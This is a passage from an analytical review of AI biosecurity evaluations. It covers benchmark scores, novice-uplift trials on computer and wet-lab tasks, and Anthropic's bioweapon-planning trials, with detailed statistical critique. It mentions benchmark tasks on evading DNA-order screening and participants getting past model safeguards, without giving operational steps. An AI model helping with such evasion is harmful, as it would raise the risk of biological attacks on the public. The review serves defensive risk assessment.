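The date on which models "passed the experts" therefore varies by more than a year, depending on the test. In the table, models generally passed the experts earlier on tests where the experts scored lower. With only four tests, this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because a benchmark's writers decide how hard it will be for people. A score of 45% is far above the specialists' score on VCT but well below the 64% that experts scored on one group of AISI's image questions.

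Developers have also begun to test skills for which no expert baseline exists yet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several such tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6.2 that November. In one, the model had to predict whether 21 unpublished experiments, supplied by seven academics, would support a given hypothesis. In another, it ran weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further human direction, and OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for what would be worrying. OpenAI also gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and invited them to draw out dangerous new ideas. They judged that the model struggled to combine known concepts into a novel threat. Their judgment is hard to weigh because it comes from only two people and OpenAI has kept the findings secret, but it agrees with the weaker results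 on new reasoning in ABC-Bench and LabBench.

### Whether high scores mean more danger

These scores matter for policy because developers rely on them heavily. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations that developers had published by June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They concluded that the evaluations as a whole did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

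Ho and Berg argued that finding the error in a ProtocolQA protocol proves little about how much an attacker would gain, because the attacker could look up the correct version. Another common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, which they thought often resembled a science quiz. They rated VCT well above both because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses, but they doubted that anyone could infer real uplift from questions in this format.

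The other part is physical. People acquire much laboratory skill only through hands-on practice, and an attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. A model can score 100% on every test in the table without showing that it can supply either. Peppin and colleagues had pointed to the same gap in the planning trials, and they called for assessments with clear controls and closer resemblance to real conditions.

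Ho and Berg did not find these objections decisive. In their reading, virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They also argued that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that VCT shows models have a good deal of it, which should worry anyone who thought this knowledge was the barrier. They added that many people already have access to laboratories. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, similarly told Chow that models used to have only theoretical knowledge and were now gaining "a concerning amount" of practical knowledge.

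SecureBio responds to the criticism that each test is narrow by combining several, as Cai described. This covers more topics, but no number of written tests measures hands-on skill or the use of equipment, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Ho and Berg come close to making a better defence of the benchmarks, which is that a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that can't answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be much help to an amateur with a failing experiment, but a model that can answer them might be very helpful or might leave the real obstacles in place. On this view, low scores were evidence of safety while models were weak, and losing that evidence is itself a reason for caution. This is why Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the company said that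 it could no longer rule out a serious biological risk. It also means that further gains on the same tests, such as from 60% to 80%, add little once a model is far ahead of the experts, because its scores have already stopped being evidence of safety.

The disagreement is about why amateurs fail. The VCT results are alarming if amateurs mostly lack good advice, but matter much less if they mostly can't do the laboratory work. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that a doctoral researcher gives. A test that a model takes by itself can't show which explanation is right. Scale AI went further by having novices answer such questions with and without a model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, on the trial in a real laboratory, describes a "considerable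 gap" between what benchmarks had suggested and what models could achieve there.

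## Novices with AI on computer-based biology tasks

By 2025, models could outscore virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but it was unclear whether beginners could get the same answers from them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), written mainly by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. It used computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks to compare novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet.

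### Recruitment and tasks

Ten of the novices had mostly non-science backgrounds, such as English literature, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions for $28 an hour, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They earned $50 an hour, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single coding or design task.

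| Task set | Content | Time limit per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques, troubleshooting, calculation | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills | 1.5 hours | 28 |
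| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with up to five parts | 6 hours | 20 |
| ABC-Bench | Coding tasks in biology | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 13 hours | 1 |

Participants counted as novices based on their own accounts of their backgrounds. One control participant's notes refer to past laboratory work, and some participants had experience testing language models.

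Novices with AI could put the same question to several models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use Claude Opus 4 once Anthropic released it halfway through the study. Once an hour, they could use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

The control group could use ordinary search and other sources but no language model, and had to switch to Google's plain "Web" results to avoid AI summaries. The researchers could not detect chatbot use outside the study's platform, but thought it unlikely because most people on the written tasks worked in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers. The same arrangement gave the control group little of the incentive a real attacker would have to keep working on a hard question.

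### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 20% success rate has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but larger when success is common. In the earlier invented example, where the model raised success from 40% to 64%, the ratio of success rates is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 2.7.

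After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly 3.4 times as many correct answers, or 12 more per hundred questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the result as a 4.16-fold "accuracy uplift", which overstates the increase in correct answers.

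Even the lower end of the interval is a large effect, and much clearer than anything in the 2023 and 2024 trials. But novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. The evidence also comes from fewer people than the total of 57 suggests, because the ten non-scientists must have produced close to 400 answers, compared with about 60 attempts at the coding and design tasks. Each person worked in both conditions, which removes differences in ability between the groups but doesn't show how ten other people would have done.

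Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The gains varied a lot, including between tasks within ABC-Bench.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
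| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |
| ABC-Bench, evading DNA-order screening | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Undefined |

VCT has the largest ratio and only the third-largest difference, because its control group scored so low.

### Control scores near the floor

The control group's 5.1% on VCT is close to what guessing would give. Each question lists four to ten statements. Guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements, because only one of the 16 possible selections is correct, and almost never with ten.

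With accuracy that low, a few answers can change the ratio substantially. Two people attempted each of the 60 questions, so if the answers were split evenly between the conditions, 5.1% is about three correct answers out of 60. Two more correct answers in that condition would have reduced the ratio from 5.4 to 3.3, but the difference only from about 23 points to 19.

The gain itself does not come from how the tests were marked. Zhang and colleagues also scored VCT and the two similar tests by how many changes an answer needed to become correct, which gives credit for near misses. Novices with models did better on this measure too, at every 30-minute checkpoint.

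The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The control group had only a search engine, and VCT's questions were designed to be hard to answer with one. The results show that models help a great deal with such questions, but probably overstate how much models help with everything an attacker would need to know, much of which is easier to find online.

On Long-Form Virology, by contrast, the models made no clear difference, and the control group scored 58%, well above the floor. Participants received the published paper that the exercise was based on and had two hours to study it, so they had to interpret the paper but not find it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of clear uplift to the supplied paper, which is plausible. But only 15 people attempted the task, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate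 uplift. If the supplied paper is the explanation, much of the uplift on literature-based tasks comes from finding and digesting the right source, and would be smaller for an attacker who already had it.

### The comparison with experts

Four of the task sets had scores from human experts working without AI, and novices with models scored higher than the experts on three. These included the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where novices scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%, and VCT, where novices scored 27.7% and experts about 22%. Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

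The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to an hour and a half. The extra time doesn't explain the novices' success, since the control group had just as long and its scores barely improved between checkpoints. But experts can use an extra hour far better than novices can, so they might have overtaken the novices if given equal time. The novices' 6-point lead on VCT looks especially easy to close.

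The result also doesn't show how well experts perform with models. OpenAI's 2024 trial found larger gains among experts than students, although the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. If experts still gain more, AI could bring novices up to the level of specialists working without it, while widening the gap between novices and specialists who use it.

### Models alone often beat novices with models

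The best model working alone outscored novices with access to models on most task sets for which the researchers had both scores. It scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, about twice the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with their 42.2%. On VCT, novices who could consult o3 and several other models scored 27.7%, while o3 alone had scored 43.8% when the test came out, though possibly on different questions.

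Part of the gap arises because the researchers could pick out the best model afterwards, while a novice facing several confident, conflicting answers could not. Novices scored about the same as the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% vs. 41.1%).

The rest seems to come from how people used the models. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt over which model to believe. One VCT participant got contradictory advice from Claude and Gemini and had to research the point independently. Checking is usually sensible, but a beginner who rejects a model's answer will often be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes the same pattern outside biology. People taking a test with AI help scored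 below the AI alone, because they sometimes accepted its mistakes and sometimes rejected its correct advice.

Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, with novices using models scoring 27.8% and the best model alone scoring 21.1%. This is weak evidence that people improve on the model's answers, because the set had only 18 questions. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

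A model's score is therefore a poor forecast of what a novice will achieve with it. The best model's score was roughly right as a forecast on some sets but off by a factor of two on another, so no fixed discount would correct it. *CentaurBench*, a benchmark of ordinary work tasks, separately tests how well a model does a job itself and how well it advises a weaker worker doing the same job. The weaker worker is another model, which makes the test easy to repeat but leaves out human mistakes.

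The discount may also shrink without any new model, if novices learn to ask better questions or simply to trust the strongest model more.

### Copied answers

According to the study's automated coding of participants' notes, about 80% of those with AI asked a model directly for an answer at least once, for instance by pasting in the question. Their written responses were longer and more often formatted as step-by-step lists, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the responses often contained model-written text.

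Copying a model's answer is as good as understanding it for an attacker who only needs a correct answer, but it changes what the trial measured. When a participant pasted in a question and submitted the reply, the measured uplift is mostly the difference between the model's own score and the control group's. The participant may have learned nothing that would help when the next step went wrong. One person who took the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test wrote of finding answers more than learning the underlying principles.

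Novices also could not reliably tell when a copied answer was wrong. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a benchmark could waste weeks in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. They base this on the 89.6% of participants with models who gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This figure is weak evidence because it counts notes that did not mention a struggle with refusals, and many of the questions were ordinary biology that no model would refuse. The published percentages also fit a total of 77, more than the number of people in the study, so they probably count some people more than once. When the researchers ran four models without human participants on Long-Form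 Virology, the most sensitive of the longer tasks, two refused most or all of the prompts.

### AISI's protocol-writing study

AISI tested a task closer to an attacker's needs by having people without a scientific background write complete protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from scratch. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

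Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". Like the Scale AI figure, it is an odds ratio, so how much more likely success became depends on the success rate without AI, which AISI's report does not give.

| If this share succeeded without AI | An odds ratio of 4.7 means this share with AI | Ratio | Difference |
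|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 points |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 points |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 | 36 points |

"Almost five times more likely" is therefore roughly accurate only if almost nobody in the control group succeeded, in which case AI produced few extra successes. If many in the control group succeeded, AI produced far more extra successes but raised the success rate by much less than a factor of five.

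AISI has also not said how many people took part, which models they used, how long they had or whether the models' safeguards were on. If AISI calculated the interval in the standard way from independent attempts, an interval that narrow requires at least about 230 protocols. That would make the study one of the larger misuse trials, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

AISI does not say whether it marked the novices' work with the automatic judge it uses for model-written protocols. If it did, the group with AI may have had an advantage, because AISI had validated the judge on such protocols.

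Here too, a novice could have passed by asking a model for a protocol and submitting it, because models had been producing feasible protocols by themselves since late 2024. The result is still a fair measure of access to instructions, because a real attacker could do the same. But AISI notes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to write.

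## Novices with AI in a real laboratory

A novice can pass a written test by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice also has to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the first large randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of the people with AI finished the main set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. Researchers still disagree about why the models helped so little.

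### Eight weeks without an instructor

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

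The five tasks stood in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of a particular genetic molecule in a sample. The researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody worked through a complete route to a dangerous virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment did, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

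The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before random assignment. A firewall then blocked AI tools for the control group, and only 4 of its 76 members reported occasionally using AI. The two groups' AI use therefore differed more than in most uplift studies.

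Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success. After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They did not yet know who was in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

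### Results by task

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks, which were cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with AI did so, as did five without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 points | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.06 |
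| Cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring a genetic molecule | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.76 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The P values come from a one-sided test of whether AI helped. A two-sided test, which also allows for AI hindering performance, would have roughly doubled the P value for cell culture.

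The most convincing gain is still in cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who came to at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group (P = 0.025). This second comparison needs some caution because leaving out dropouts can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for testing several tasks, whereas OpenAI did in 2024. A modest gain seems likely, but the trial doesn't establish it.

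More people produced the virus with AI than without it (14 compared with 9), but fewer completed the whole set of tasks. Of the 14, 4 had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of the 9 in the control group. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on cloning, the one task on which the AI group did worse.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual success rates were far lower, which cut the trial's power.

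If AI doubled the chance of success from the control group's 6.6% to 13.2%, about 10 people in the AI group would succeed on average, compared with 5 in the control group. But with 5 successes in the control group, the exact test that Hong and colleagues used would require 13 in the AI group for a significant result. Both totals would also vary by chance, and adding up the probabilities of all the significant combinations gives about a 29% chance of detecting the doubling.

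A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 280 people in each group, nearly four times as many. Hong and colleagues report a somewhat higher power, 36%, for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect. They may have used an approximate formula, which tends to give higher power than the exact test when successes are rare.

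Once a trial has results, its confidence intervals are a better guide than its power calculation. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, far below the planned gain of 21.6 points. But the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned ratio of about 2.1 (40.4% divided by 18.8%). The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help many more novices finish, but it can't rule out that they doubled a very small number of finishers.

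### Partial progress and the 1.4-fold estimate

Nine successes among 153 people provide little information, so Hong and colleagues also examined how far each person got. They divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model of how far people got put the probability that AI helped between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

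Hong and colleagues' best-known estimate, a 1.4-fold gain, comes from a Bayesian analysis of all five tasks together. The analysis starts with a loose assumption about how large the effect might be and updates it with the data. It treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. The researchers then used the analysis to predict how new participants would do on a new task of the same general kind.

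On this estimate, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are not many for estimating how much AI's effect varies between tasks. The estimate also describes success on one task with the equipment and materials provided, so it does not mean that 1.4 times as many novices could build a virus. It is still the best available summary of the trial, and it points to a modest gain.

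### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast for completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
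|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. The virologists mostly misjudged beginners, expecting far too many to succeed. But they predicted the smallest proportional gain from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the Bayesian estimate for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists this may be luck, but it is a reason not to conclude that laboratory experience made people worse at judging AI.

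The forecasters also estimated the risk that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They were then asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%, for a fivefold gain in the laboratory.

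The forecasters didn't expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. They made these forecasts before anyone had worked out in detail where the AI group went wrong.

### Where the cloning attempts failed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND studied participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates first on a part of the cloning task that needs no laboratory skill. Before joining any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a method that would join them. They could do this on a computer, so a capable model should have been a great help.

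The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made it look as if the other 44 had failed for lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded what each person used in their final attempt.

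| Outcome of the cloning task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Only 29 people therefore started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Based on the original count, the success rate would have been 21%.

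Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%", and they are right to be cautious. People who found a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. As a rough upper limit, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. Better advice could have turned a small deficit into a lead of up to 14 points, but about two-thirds of the AI group would still have failed.

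The recount covers only people who had AI, so it can't show that the models made anyone worse at planning. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, although the AI group made its first requests sooner. The models seem to have helped people choose materials faster, but not more accurately.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. That matters for novices, who often don't know what information a model needs. However, the finding is about the models' advice, and novices might ignore good advice or carry it out badly.

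### Missing skill or bad advice

Many biologists would have predicted the result, because they see tacit knowledge as the main barrier. Olvera notes in *Tacit Knowledge* that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to handle a pipette (a precise tool for moving liquid) properly. If novices fail because they lack that kind of skill, better instructions will not help them much.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that helping with one or two steps of a long process changes little, because seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success will all succeed less than 1% of the time. But if AI multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.42, to 71%, the whole process would succeed about 9% of the time, more than ten times as often. Her argument therefore depends on AI being of little use for the physical steps, as she believes.

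Some of the trial's results support her. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 failed, and more than 80% of the AI group never produced the virus. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, on how hard it is to get from genetic material to a working virus.

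Yet the novices did best at some of the tasks that should have depended most on practice. Most of the control group learned to measure small volumes accurately, and more than half kept their cells alive through the required stages without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be much harder. AI seemed to help most with cell culture and brought no gain in cloning, much of which could be worked out on paper. If missing hand skills were the whole explanation, the pattern should have been the reverse.

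Bad advice explains the cloning result better. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants noticed, and between the second and eighth weeks the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Of the 65 people with AI who failed at cloning, 31 had used a plan that could not work and 17 had a workable one. The other 17 never requested materials, and either explanation could apply to them.

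The way people used the models may also have held them back. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped the model. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. This is weak evidence that more use would not have helped, because results varied so much between individuals.

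On balance, the evidence suggests that bad advice from the models was the main reason the AI group gained nothing in cloning, and therefore an important reason for the null result on the main outcome. Nobody has published a similar recount for virus production, where lack of hands-on skill, lack of time and bad advice are all plausible causes. If the models' mistakes caused much of the failure, better models could raise novices' success rates without teaching any hand skills. If the rest was due to lack of practice, the gains would level off well below the models' scores on written tests. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, compared with o3's 43.8% in 2025.

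### Smaller laboratory studies

The Los Alamos pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was much smaller and used an easier task. Ten laboratory employees who had never worked in biology had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it.

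That difference is consistent with a real benefit, but a split at least this favourable to AI would occur about one time in four if o1 had no effect. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes for the control group, but it describes only two, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

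The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that accepted sound and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers found the video and sound distracting and mostly went back to text. The researchers switched to o1, which did not have this problem, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, adds that such confident mistakes can lead people to improvise unsafely.

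The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy, since people without AI could mostly complete it with some help. Active Site's core tasks were too hard, since so few people in either group finished them. A useful task would fall between the two in difficulty, and finding one takes trial runs with many volunteers. The Los Alamos team suggested making an easy task harder by limiting time or supplies.

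AISI has reported less detail about its own laboratory work. Its checks of model-written protocols are evidence that the instructions work, but not that a beginner could follow them. Transformer also reported that AISI's internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. As stated, this is not a finding of uplift, because novices in the Active Site control group also succeeded at tasks that experts had thought hard. Showing how much of the success came from AI would require a comparison with a control group.

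### Repeating the trial

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and no comparable public trial with 2026 models had appeared by November 2026. METR, whose staff helped run the trial, had proposed repeating such studies about every six months. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running, so testing each model this way before release is unrealistic. METR therefore suggests a separate series of trials to check whether the benchmarks that companies run before release are still being interpreted correctly. This approach works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

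Skilled staff are harder to find than money for a trial like this one, which occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the expense is fixed, so adding another model costs relatively little.

The trial also covered only one danger, an untrained person learning to do laboratory work. METR expects studies of expert teams attempting something new to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for original research. Even for novices, the trial could overstate or understate the danger. Participants got a working laboratory and all their materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But they could study only during sessions, could not ask anyone for help, and had only eight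 weeks to learn.

Finally, METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good ones take months to develop. The power calculation strengthens this argument. If a trial with 153 people would usually miss a doubling of a small success rate, a company that waited for a significant result would probably act only after the effect was large.

A new British institution may eventually provide some of the missing capacity. In autumn 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million, much of it in computing, model credits and access to models. According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. But the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists detecting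 outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments as the first priorities, with no mention of uplift trials.

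## Developers' own planning trials with novices and experts

Nobody has publicly repeated the Active Site trial with newer models. The closest thing to a repeated human trial is a series Anthropic began in early 2025, in which people wrote plans for biological attacks or dangerous laboratory work to test successive Claude models. Participants spent a few days writing, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and outside specialists marked the plans. Anthropic reported the results in the system cards it publishes with new models. It changed the participants, the task, the time allowed and its pass marks over the series, so only some of the results are comparable.

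### Novices planning an attack

The trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 used groups of 8 to 10 novices, hired through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. They had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

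The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced an uplift of 1.53 times on Deloitte's updated rubric. Sonnet 4's figure may be a little low, because its group used an early version that was probably less capable. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

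Anthropic reported each average with a margin of 11 to 13 points but did not define the margin. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, Opus 4's lead over the control group is clearly statistically significant, and Sonnet 4's is borderline.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as much, and no model could have reached the upper limit. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it meant the difference between the groups' scores, which could not exceed 0.75.

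At 2.53, Opus 4 was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That was sensible, because the same Opus 4 plans would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported the company's chief scientist as saying that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create biological weapons. The trial supports the narrower claim that novices wrote much better plans with Opus 4 and that none of the plans would have worked.

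### Biologists and a virus protocol

In November 2025, alongside Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published results from a harder exercise. People with doctoral-level training in biology had to write the full step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic called them experts but later described them as biologists without expertise in biological weapons or defence. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which had 18 critical points where a single mistake would make the whole procedure fail. In the 2026 editions, the rubric had 96 marks in total.

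| Model and release | People with / without the model | Days allowed | Score with model | Score without | Ratio | Average critical failures | Fewest in one plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Not given | Not given | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 | Not given |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Not given | 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 | Not given |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 10 / 11 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 | Not given |
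| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 / 6 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 / 6 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 4.3 | 2 |

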